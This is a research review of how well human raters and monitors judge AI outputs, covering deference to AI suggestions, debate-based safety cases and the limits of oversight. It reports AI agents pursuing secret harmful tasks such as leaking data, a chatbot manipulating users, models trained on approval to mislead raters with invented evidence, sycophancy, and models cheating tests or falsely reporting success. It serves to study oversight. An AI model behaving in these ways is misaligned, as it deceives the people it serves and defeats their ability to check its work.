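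People judge an AI system only in Hidden Agenda, Web of Lies and SHADE-Arena. In the other six tests, they answer questions themselves, which is often harder than checking someone else's answer. The 12.5% score on Humanity's Last Exam therefore shows how little raters know about its subjects, but doesn't measure how often they would approve a wrong answer.

The GPQA figure is also flawed because the correct answer was always the first option on the screen. People chose it 38% of the time, but nobody can tell how many of them knew the answer and how many just tend to pick the first option.

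When raters judged whether transcripts were suspicious, their majority verdict was about as accurate as calling every transcript suspicious. The majority was right on 121 of the 184 transcripts in the test set (66%), and 202 of the 306 transcripts across the three datasets were deceptive (also 66%). Raters clearly did better than that on Hidden Agenda and worse on SHADE-Arena. But real AI agents will mostly behave harmlessly, so calling everything suspicious would be useless for monitoring them.

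In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent has an ordinary task, such as organising emails, and a secret harmful one, such as leaking private information. Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript deceptive if the agent completed both tasks, and not deceptive if it completed only the ordinary one. If an agent completed the ordinary task but tried and failed to leak information, the transcript would therefore be labelled not deceptive, and a rater who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues, who also used SHADE-Arena, found a transcript in which an AI model had correctly described a leak that the label didn't reflect. Some of the raters' apparent errors may therefore be due to incorrect labels.

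Hidden Agenda has a different weakness. Its raters may have noticed a difference in style between the deceptive and harmless transcripts, as well as the manipulation itself. The deceptive transcripts came from an experiment in which a chatbot posed as a tutor and tried to get people to do something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link. For the harmless transcripts, the researchers kept the opening of a real conversation and had another AI model write the rest.

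### Tasks chosen for AI safety

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people in July and August 2026. Each of the 3,957 items got three judgements without assistance and three with each of two kinds of AI assistance. Without assistance, the majority judgement was right on 62.5% of the items, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This near-tie doesn't mean that people generally keep up with AI, because the researchers looked for tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes and on which an AI model scored below 70%. For example, they rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the model got 95.8% of it right.

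| Dataset | What people had to do | Majority of three people | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | Decide whether a household robot should carry out a task | 84.7% | 78.3% |
| FACTS Search | Answer a factual question | 80.4% | 81.2% |
| CulturalBench | Mark each proposed answer to a question about a culture true or false | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| SHADE-Arena | Decide whether an AI agent is behaving suspiciously | 61.0% | 68.9% |
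| Liar's Bench | Decide whether an AI assistant's last message is deceptive | 46.9% | 46.6% |
| AttuneBench | Choose the better of two AI replies | 46.1% | 53.4% |
| BBEH-Safety | Solve a reasoning problem | 39.9% | 49.2% |
| Difference Awareness | Answer a question about bias and fairness, based on laws and medical sources | 37.9% | 84.5% |

These figures cover only the test items. In SafeAgentBench, SHADE-Arena, Liar's Bench and AttuneBench, which supply about half of all the items, people judge what an AI system does, says or should do. In the other four, people answer a question. The majority was right on about 62% of the items that involved judging an AI system and 67% of the others. Accuracy varies far more within each group than between the two, so whether a task counts as "oversight" predicts very little about how well people will do it.

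Liar's Bench and AttuneBench both offer two possible answers, and on both the majority did no better than chance. The AttuneBench result shows that raters are bad at guessing a stranger's preference without context. They chose between two replies without seeing the earlier conversation, and the correct answer was whichever reply the original user had preferred. In one case, the user preferred a reply that ended by asking about a film they had watched, which made sense only to someone who knew that the film had come up before. The result is troubling because choosing between two replies is the standard task in RLHF, but it doesn't show that raters' own preferences are unreliable.

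The SafeAgentBench result is the most encouraging, but it comes from only 11 people, who averaged about 175 judgements each. A few unusually careful or careless raters could change it noticeably.

Results also vary between studies that use the same benchmark. In Xu and colleagues' study, the raters' majority judgment was right on 42.2% of SHADE-Arena transcripts and 69.4% of FACTS Search questions. In Shi and colleagues' study, it was right on 61.0% of the transcripts and 80.4% of the questions. The two studies used different people and interfaces, and their SHADE-Arena test sets were small (64 and 105 transcripts). Developers should probably test their own raters instead of relying on a figure from a paper.

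### Mistakes that people and AI don't share

People can improve on an AI system that is more accurate than they are if they are right where it is wrong. In Shi and colleagues' study, the majority was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0% of items.

Adding a second AI model to Sonnet would have helped less than adding people. If the more accurate judgment had always been chosen on each test item, Sonnet and people together would have scored 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall, but its errors overlapped more with Sonnet's.

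People and Sonnet disagreed on 66 household tasks that spelled out the objects and actions involved, and people were right on 49 of them. People correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet was better at recognising safe tasks, where it was right in 15 disagreements and people in one. People may simply have been more cautious, but their higher overall accuracy in these disagreements fits the idea that people judge near and familiar consequences well.

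People were less suspicious than Sonnet on one part of Liar's Bench, in which an AI trading agent receives an insider tip and then reports to its manager. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly, while people wrongly called only two deceptive that Sonnet judged correctly. But Sonnet caught four deceptive reports that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed. People scored better, but they may not be the better monitors if missing a deceptive report is much worse than investigating an honest one.

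A pattern can also come from the way researchers built a test. When people disagreed with Sonnet on CulturalBench questions, they were right 96 times and wrong 23 times if Sonnet had marked several answers true, and right 20 times and wrong 133 times if it had marked exactly one. But 1,141 of the 1,227 questions have exactly one true answer, so a program could spot many of Sonnet's errors just by counting how many answers it marked true.

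In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini left people less to correct. Only the people were right on 8.9% of the test questions, only the AI on 27.9%, and neither on 22.2%. The researchers then read the transcripts on which people and the AI disagreed. In Hidden Agenda, people caught attempts to coax a researcher's email address out of the user, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed things that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI noticed wrong amounts in routine work. These differences are plausible, but the Hidden Agenda test set had only 13 disagreements, and the researchers described the patterns after seeing the answers.

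### Help that shows evidence, and help that shows a verdict

All three studies also tested whether AI assistance makes people more accurate. Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of raters, averaging 72 people each, on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's work. Individual raters were right 67.3% of the time unaided. A list of search results with relevant quotations from websites raised accuracy to 73.3%, and no other selection improved it significantly.

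The quotations helped even though the AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences. When the AI's verdict, which raters didn't see, was correct, the quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, raters' accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without them, not a significant difference. An AI can find a useful source but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who sees only the source can draw a better one.

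Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, so the fuller help gave no clear benefit overall. Another group saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate, and was right 64.9% of the time, no better than unaided raters. This was a weak test of debate because the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, and raters had to read twice as much text as in any other group.

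Shi and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy in a study where average accuracy barely changed. In one kind of assistance, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument for it. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured.

| | Without assistance | With Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Items that Sonnet got right by itself | 76% | 84% |
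| Items that Sonnet got wrong by itself | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |

(The first row is calculated from the published figures.) Sonnet was right on nearly two-thirds of the items, so people's modest gain on those almost made up for their large loss on the rest. But people are useful as a check on Sonnet only where it is wrong, and on those items they lost almost half of their correct answers.

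Raters often missed a correct suggestion on their screen. When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on AttuneBench.

In the other kind of assistance, Gemini split a question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. This raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but on items that Gemini got wrong by itself, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People mostly reviewed Gemini's work. On CulturalBench, for example, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions.

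The effects also varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy on the Difference Awareness questions by more than 30 points. Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26 points on FACTS Search, where the assistant could not search the web. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, the majority's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

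These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because, for each dataset, different people worked with and without assistance, and the records don't show that the researchers assigned them at random. In an early version of the data, FACTS Search questions also had about seven answers each without assistance and three with it. People without assistance looked better partly because larger groups vote more accurately, so the researchers removed the extra answers.

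Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it had little confidence. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% where the AI was right, but only from 19.3% to 24.6%, not a significant change, where it was wrong. Even when the AI's own answer was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. A possible reason accuracy didn't fall on those questions is that people got so few of them right to begin with.

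In Xu and colleagues' study, splitting questions into smaller ones raised the majority's accuracy on long texts from 37.5% to 62.5% across 16 questions. But it failed on all 17 transcripts where the question was about suspicious behaviour. In one, an AI tutor tried to make a user click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The people who helped with the smaller questions couldn't correct this, because the AI combined the answers itself.

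### Practice and pay

Inexperience probably caused some of the errors in these studies. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same pool of workers, single unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. By then, many had practised on this task and on similar ones for other teams. Weaker raters may also have been less likely to return, which would raise the average without any learning.

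In the repeat experiment, the majority was right 85.8% of the time. The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the first experiment. If that figure is correct, practice mostly removed errors that pooling the raters' judgments would have removed anyway. If the correct figure is 80.6%, practice also reduced the errors that raters shared.

Once they had improved, individual raters judged the 280 difficult sentences correctly 74.1% of the time without help, and showing them search results with quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and its confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. An employer who tests an assistant on new raters and then keeps using it for years could therefore make experienced raters less accurate.

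Jain and colleagues also tested whether raters would do better if offered double their hourly pay for being right at least 80% of the time. Unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus seemed to help more on the sentences that the AI misjudged, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but this was only just statistically significant. Laziness seems unlikely to explain most of the errors, though a bigger bonus or a longer experiment might have had more effect.

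### Choosing between the person and the AI

If people and AI make different mistakes, a developer could combine their answers by asking people only when the AI is unsure. Jain and colleagues used people's answers for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less, and the AI's answers for the rest. The combined answers were right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When the people also saw search results and quotations, accuracy rose to 91.3%. That group could include people who had taken part before, so practice may explain part of the second gain.

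The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave good results on the same sentences, so the first figure is probably a little too high. The threshold still worked with the new ratings in the repeat experiment, where the combination of AI and unaided people was right 90.3% of the time.

The rule worked much less well outside fact-checking. In Xu and colleagues' study, the best version of the rule was right on 69.3% of the questions and the AI alone on 68.9%, a difference of about four questions out of 952. The rule sent people just nine of the 85 questions that only they got right. On the others, the AI was wrong but its confidence was not low. For suspicious behaviour, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

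Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures, adjustments to those measures, and pairings of people with AI models. Even when they picked the best rule for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's in each combination after seeing the test results, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the person and the AI alone. One learned rule always chose Gemini's answer, so it missed all 418 test items that people got right and Gemini got wrong. Another chose the human answer on only 54 of 3,163 items.

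The unsafe household tasks show how this happens. Sonnet answered each question five times, and the agreement between its answers was used as its confidence. On 39 of these tasks, Sonnet accepted the task all five times and all three people refused it. Both sides were then equally confident, so the rule, which favoured the AI in a tie, chose Sonnet's wrong answer. Asking Sonnet more times wouldn't have helped if it made the same mistake every time.

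Better calibration doesn't solve this problem either. An AI system can be perfectly calibrated and still give a developer no way to find its mistakes, like a rater who answers "fifty-fifty" to everything. Jain and colleagues succeeded because their fact-checker's confidence was lower on the sentences it got wrong.

A developer could instead use the type of question to decide whether to ask people or AI. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini a written description of the questions on which people had done better than AI in Xu and colleagues' study, including simple factual searches and signs of emotional manipulation. The model then decided from each question's text whether to ask people or use its own answer. On average, this method was about one point less accurate than always using the model's answer, a difference that could be chance. It was significantly more accurate on Liar's Bench and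 significantly less accurate on CulturalBench. GPT-5.4-mini may have applied the description badly, since it sometimes put the same puzzle in different categories. But the result also suggests that a pattern found with one set of questions and raters may not hold with another.

### Expert graders

None of these experiments shows how well experts would do. Xu and colleagues note that using specialists might change the results considerably, especially on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, where most people lack the knowledge to begin. The results for GPQA's specialists and METR's software maintainers suggest that expertise helps but that experts still make many errors.

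Hong's comparison of AI models on Epoch AI's own work also relies on human graders. Most of the tasks have no answer key, so grading by knowledgeable people is probably the best measure available. The marks are precise to the extent that a second expert, grading the same work without seeing the first marks, would give similar ones.

The fact-checking study also relied on experts for its ground truth. Three people with special training in fact-checking judged each sentence, and Jain and colleagues took the majority verdict as correct. They looked through some of these verdicts and found them very accurate, but they don't report how often the three experts agreed. If each expert was right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on 2.8% of the sentences, and a perfect rater would score 97.2%. If the experts tended to make the same errors, the majority would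 be wrong more often.

Shi and colleagues required the labels in their datasets to be at least 90% accurate, so up to a tenth could be wrong. That matters because the main result, that people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items, is not much larger. When a yes-or-no question has the wrong label and people disagree with the AI, whichever of them is mistaken is scored as correct. For example, one SafeAgentBench item is labeled as a task a robot should refuse because it involves slicing a potato without guidance. The researchers consider that label debatable, but a rater who saw nothing wrong with slicing the potato would have been marked wrong.

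## How training for approval and deference to AI mislead raters

A developer who tests raters on questions with known answers learns how well they judge the mix of outputs in the test. The result can go out of date even if the raters don't change, because developers train new models partly on what raters approve, and this changes which mistakes raters see next. Raters may also judge less independently once they know that a system is usually right.

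### The errors change and the raters don't

Suppose half of a model's outputs are bad, and raters pass 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, they pass 475 good ones and 25 bad ones, so 5% of what they pass is bad.

Suppose raters pass 475 good outputs and 25 of 500 bad ones, so 5% of what they pass is bad. Suppose also that those 25 have a kind of flaw these raters always miss, such as a plausible but invented quotation, while the other 475 bad outputs have flaws they always catch. Training rewards the model for approval. If the model can't get better at the task, it can still win more approval by making fewer of the mistakes that raters catch and more of the ones they miss. Once half of its 500 bad outputs have flaws that raters miss, they pass 250 bad outputs along with the 475 good ones, and 34% of what they pass is bad.

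| Per 1,000 outputs | Before training | After training, if the model can't improve | After training, if the model learns to imitate what raters passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 500 | 500 | 950 |
| Bad, and raters catch it | 475 | 250 | 0 |
| Bad, and raters miss it | 25 | 250 | 50 |
| Raters pass | 500 | 725 | about 950 |
| Share of passed outputs that are bad | 5% | 34% | 5% |

The raters apply the same standards throughout. If the model can't improve, the developer sees approval rise from 50% to 72.5% even though the model does good work no more often than before. Repeating the original test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the raters would still judge the old outputs accurately.

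The results in the last column are much better. A model that can do the task can learn from approval to do it well, and most of its outputs become good. But these raters miss every mistake it still makes, so asking them to look again won't help.

Selecting for approval therefore does more harm when it is easier for a model to make bad work look better than to do better work. It also does more harm when raters miss the same flaws, because training on majority verdicts will favour the flaws that most raters miss.

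### Accuracy before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared how well people judged a model's outputs before and after the model was trained on approval. It used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run the program.

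The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other imitated general preferences from a public site where users compare chatbots. There weren't enough human ratings for the programming task, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. Pilot raters had written only 2.4 tests per program on average, and simple ones. This substitute reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation between raters (0.63).

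| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before | Raters' error rate, after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before | Wrong outputs that raters approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after it was trained for approval, but the model was rarely more accurate. For one version of the reading model, the raters' judgments were worse than chance.

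The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. Reduced effort can't explain it either, because the readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

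After training, the raters' usual checks stopped working. Before it, wrong arguments often contradicted themselves, and wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, wrong arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing, while some wrong programs passed every test the rater tried. In lens model terms, the raters kept using the same cues, but those cues no longer predicted whether the output was right.

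Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training itself.

### A dispute over the training

Ordinary training may produce this result less easily than the experiment suggests. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that serious bugs in the set-up may account for much of what Wen and colleagues found.

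In the reading task, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to 482 tokens before the model saw them, so the model usually couldn't know the answer. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up answering with the same letter about 98% of the time, while its reward kept rising.

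They then repeated one of the three set-ups with a newer model, and gave both it and the reward model the whole passage. This time reward and accuracy rose together. When they shortened the passages again, the newer model was much less accurate, but its accuracy didn't fall during training as the older model's had. So the missing text probably doesn't fully explain that fall.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the evaluation with human raters, so nobody knows how often people would have approved the corrected model's mistakes. They also did little work on the programming task. About 30% of its problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result.

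In a reply printed with the critique, the original team says that many developers also have to shorten texts, and that it withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Some raters do lack that time, but readers of the 2024 paper would not have known about either choice.

I think both sides' results fit the table above. A model that can't see the passage can't make its answers more accurate, so it can gain approval only by making them sound better, while a model that can read the passage gains more by being right. The risk of misleading raters should then be greatest on tasks that are too hard for the model and that raters can't check. Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger, and say that optimising for the approval of a product's users has already produced misleading behaviour.

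### Agreeable answers and confident ones

Training can also teach assistants to say what people like to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, or seeking people's approval in unwanted ways. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. They also often abandoned correct answers when a user expressed doubt. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

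The researchers tested whether raters had encouraged this by analysing 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 label how the two replies in each comparison differed on 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Agreeing with the user was consistently among the best predictors of that choice. But raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

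In the Bradley-Terry model, a reply that wins 56% of the time instead of 50% has a score only 0.24 higher. This preference is weak but systematic, so collecting more comparisons won't remove it. It will matter most when two replies are otherwise equally good, or when the rater can't tell which is true. The effect on training was mixed. As Sharma and colleagues selected replies more strongly by the scores of Claude 2's reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

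Those assistants are now old, but the behaviour persists. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with later training sometimes did. When the user named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up confident answers as often as uncertain ones. The later training included example conversations as well as preferences, so the results don't show that raters alone cause the behaviour.

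*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured the effect of RLHF on both satisfaction and misleading language. After training, more than 80% of responses got the highest satisfaction rating, a rise of 48%. On a shopping task, all four kinds of misleading language it counted became more common. On political questions the increases were smaller, from about 4% for unverified claims to 10% for vague, evasive wording.

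There is less evidence about whether people notice any of this. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that they don't study how people perceive it. A rater who recognised flattery might mark it down, and a developer would want to know how often that happens.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone affects raters. They had the same AI models write in an assertive or a cautious tone, asked paid workers to mark errors, and then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The workers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than usual, partly because they were shorter, yet the workers reported more than usual.

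Mistaking an AI system's confidence for knowledge is understandable, because confidence is a useful cue in ordinary conversation, where a person who hesitates often knows less. But an AI system's tone can change without any change in its knowledge.

Few of the workers were careless. When Hosking and colleagues showed them a reply that belonged to a different question, the workers rated it below the proper reply more than 97% of the time. But they also marked the misplaced replies as less factual, though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. They seem to have formed an overall impression and let it influence the separate scores. A rubric with ten criteria may therefore give a developer far fewer than ten independent judgements.

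Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that raters reward an assertive tone, since better answers may simply sound more confident. The evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive is even weaker, because it comes from only one model. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality.

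### A team that beats both its members

All of these errors could occur even if raters had no opinion about the system they were judging. In practice, raters usually know the system is good, which can make a human-AI team look better at supervision than it is.

In the 2022 sandwiching study by Bowman and colleagues, laypeople who questioned an AI model before answering difficult questions did better than either people alone or the model alone. The researchers suggested that questioning the model helped, for example when people cross-examined it or asked for particular facts.

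In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation. On general knowledge questions, people whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people whose final answer was wrong. Those who sent no messages were right most often. Perhaps people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

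Answering the questions you know and deferring to a model on the rest can work very well. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 47.5%. A model answers 65% correctly, and does equally well on the questions the person doesn't know. Together they score 75.5% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65), without the person noticing any flaw in the model's reasoning. If a later model knows everything the person knows, combining their answers this way no longer improves on the model's own score.

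The transcripts are inconclusive. People may have sent more messages because a question was hard, in which case the extra messages didn't cause the wrong answers. The pattern was also absent from the study's other task, about long stories that people had no time to read in full. They couldn't have known those answers already, so something else must have helped them there.

### Checking an answer after seeing it

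Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that laypeople could rarely answer from memory. The topics were surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the AI model answered 75% of the questions correctly.

In the first experiment, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. Talking to the model raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by copying its answers. According to Recchia and colleagues' extended version (2025), people ended up right on 72 questions that the model had initially got wrong. In 20 of those conversations, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Getting these questions right would have been much harder if the model had been consistently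 wrong.

Half of the participants first read two AI-written arguments, one for each option. This did not significantly change their overall accuracy (73%, against 69% for the other participants), but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. They were also less inclined to follow the model. This helps catch its mistakes, but it made their stated probabilities less accurate overall because the model was usually right.

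The second experiment gave people a much better chance. The researchers hired 106 freelancers who had already completed a short version of the task, and paid them to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate.

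The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, which is not a significant difference. Specialists later judged that only 39% of the suggested questions would have pointed a layperson towards the model's mistakes.

More worryingly, people trusted the model's answer more after researching it, even when it was wrong. This may be because several of them, according to their notes, found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as a sign that it was right.

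Finding no contradiction is some evidence, but in an unfamiliar subject it is weak. Suppose someone thinks there is a 75% chance that the model is right. They would find no contradiction 95% of the time if it were right and 80% of the time if it were wrong, because they don't know where to look:

P(right, given no contradiction) = (0.75 × 0.95) / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.80) = 0.78

If the freelancers start out 75% confident in an answer and find nothing that contradicts it, their confidence should rise by only three percentage points. If they do find a contradiction, it should fall to 43%. Across all the wrong answers, their confidence should therefore average about 71% after the research. It rose on average instead, so they either gave too much weight to finding nothing or came across misleading sources.

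Participants were somewhat sensitive to the truth, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But even the last 39 participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer, became more confident in the model's mistakes.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the model's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random, so these results can't show that the AI lowered anyone's score.

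Even with equal averages, pooling answers could help one group more than the other. If everyone accepts the model's answer, each person scores 75% and gets the same 12 questions wrong, so a majority vote also scores 75%. People who research the questions alone may be no more accurate, but they are more likely to make different mistakes. Deference can turn random error into systematic error, much as the AI suggestions did for raters in the study by Shi and colleagues.

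Recchia and colleagues tested only two simple methods, and only with laypeople. They expect that experts or stronger methods might do better at this kind of supervision.

### Mistakes that people don't expect

Reviewers have learned where to look for problems mostly from other people's mistakes, which may be a poor guide to AI-written research. A file name can give away a test, and Bowkis and colleagues also point out that AI models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues. A model could therefore recognise a test from details that no human reviewer would think to check.

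Once somebody has noticed an unfamiliar mistake, it may be easy to fix, and reviewers could learn to look for it. Training on approval makes that learning harder, because it removes the mistakes reviewers have learned to catch and leaves the others. Bowkis and colleagues also expect some future arguments to rely on concepts that people can't follow at all, in which case more experience wouldn't help.

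Bowkis and colleagues give examples of current failures. On coding tasks that can't be solved, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Many of these failures are still fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues predict that later ones will be harder to catch, but they support this with arguments rather than a test of reviewers.

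The amount of AI work makes every other problem worse. Suppose reviewers read 100 papers by people, of which ten are flawed, and catch eight of the ten. AI agents then produce 1,000 papers, of which only 5% are flawed. With a tenth of the time for each paper, the reviewers catch 40% of the flawed ones. They now miss 30 flawed papers instead of two, even though the AI papers are flawed half as often.

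*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a feedback loop that could arise when agents are trained on human approvals. People who supervise AI agents have to approve one step after another, and eventually stop reading closely. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, the agents could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make close reading even less likely. The paper cites evidence for several parts of this loop, such as fatigue and people's preference for agreeable systems, but nobody has yet shown the whole loop at work.

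One of their suggestions, meant to counter deference, is that reviewers write down their own verdict before they see the AI's. The freelancers did give a first estimate, but before doing any research, when most of them could only guess. A better test would have them finish their research before giving that estimate.

### When experience still helps

Raters don't always get worse. When Jain and colleagues repeated their fact-checking study, the workers were more accurate. But the sentences came from the same chatbot both times, so the improvement doesn't show how those workers would do with a newer model that makes different mistakes.

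Experienced readers may also learn to recognise AI writing by the words and sentence patterns it often uses. This could be useful to a teacher or editor who needs to know who wrote a text, but a rater usually knows that already and needs to find out whether the text is correct. Recognising the style helps with that only if the style is connected to errors, for example if a certain vague phrase tends to appear where the model has no source. That connection can disappear, because if raters start marking the phrase down, training will teach the model to avoid it even when it has no source.

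## Predicting which judgements can be trusted

If developers could tell in advance which of their raters' verdicts were likely to be wrong, they could rely on the rest and settle the doubtful ones another way. At least one detailed AI safety plan depends on limiting how often people are wrong.

### What the debate safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In 2025 UK AISI published a sketch of one for an AI agent trained through debate. The agent would do AI research in an offline data centre, where a 12-hour run might replace a week or two of human work. During training, two AI debaters would argue about whether an answer was right, and a model imitating human judges would decide who won.

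The argument relies on what the team calls "good human input", which means that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that judges receive. The team expects random errors to average out during training, so it worries only about systematic ones. These could come from the human judges or from the model that imitates them.

The assumption covers only the small questions at the ends of the arguments, so people don't have to be able to judge the agent's research as a whole. The team imagines a computation that includes every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge consulted on every branch. It would be too large to run, but well-trained debaters should reach the same answer by following a single branch. If judges are systematically wrong about the small questions, both the full computation and the debate can be wrong.

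Some error is tolerable because the agent would need several bad actions to sabotage its research. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions in a run and sabotage requires ten bad ones. If 0.1% of its actions are bad, it takes about one bad action per run, which is too few, but at 2% it takes about 20, which is more than enough. The team can't tell where human judgement will fail, so it assumes every error has the worst possible outcome.

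To support the assumption, the team suggests holding trial debates and comparing people's answers with known answers in fields such as mathematics. It acknowledges that people who judge well where answers can be checked may judge badly elsewhere, that they may have unidentified biases, and that it is unclear how low the error rate must be. The sketch excludes questions about values, partly because people should be less biased about AI research. Even so, the team expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

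### Wrong on at most a fraction ε

Irving makes the assumption more precise in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a companion post for UK AISI. He treats the human judge as a function:

H: X → ΔY

X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. For example, H might answer "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time when asked whether a line of code contains a bug. Developers can correct for random error by asking the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer. If that answer is wrong, they have to get at the matter by asking different questions.

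Irving then assumes that people make few systematic errors, although nobody knows where they are. If μ is a distribution over questions, the assumption is:

P(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ

His proposed debate protocol uses this limit. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may replace the human answers to up to a fraction ε of all questions with any answers he chooses. If both debaters had unlimited ability, Alice could win only with an argument that survives any set of errors of that size, including the errors people actually make.

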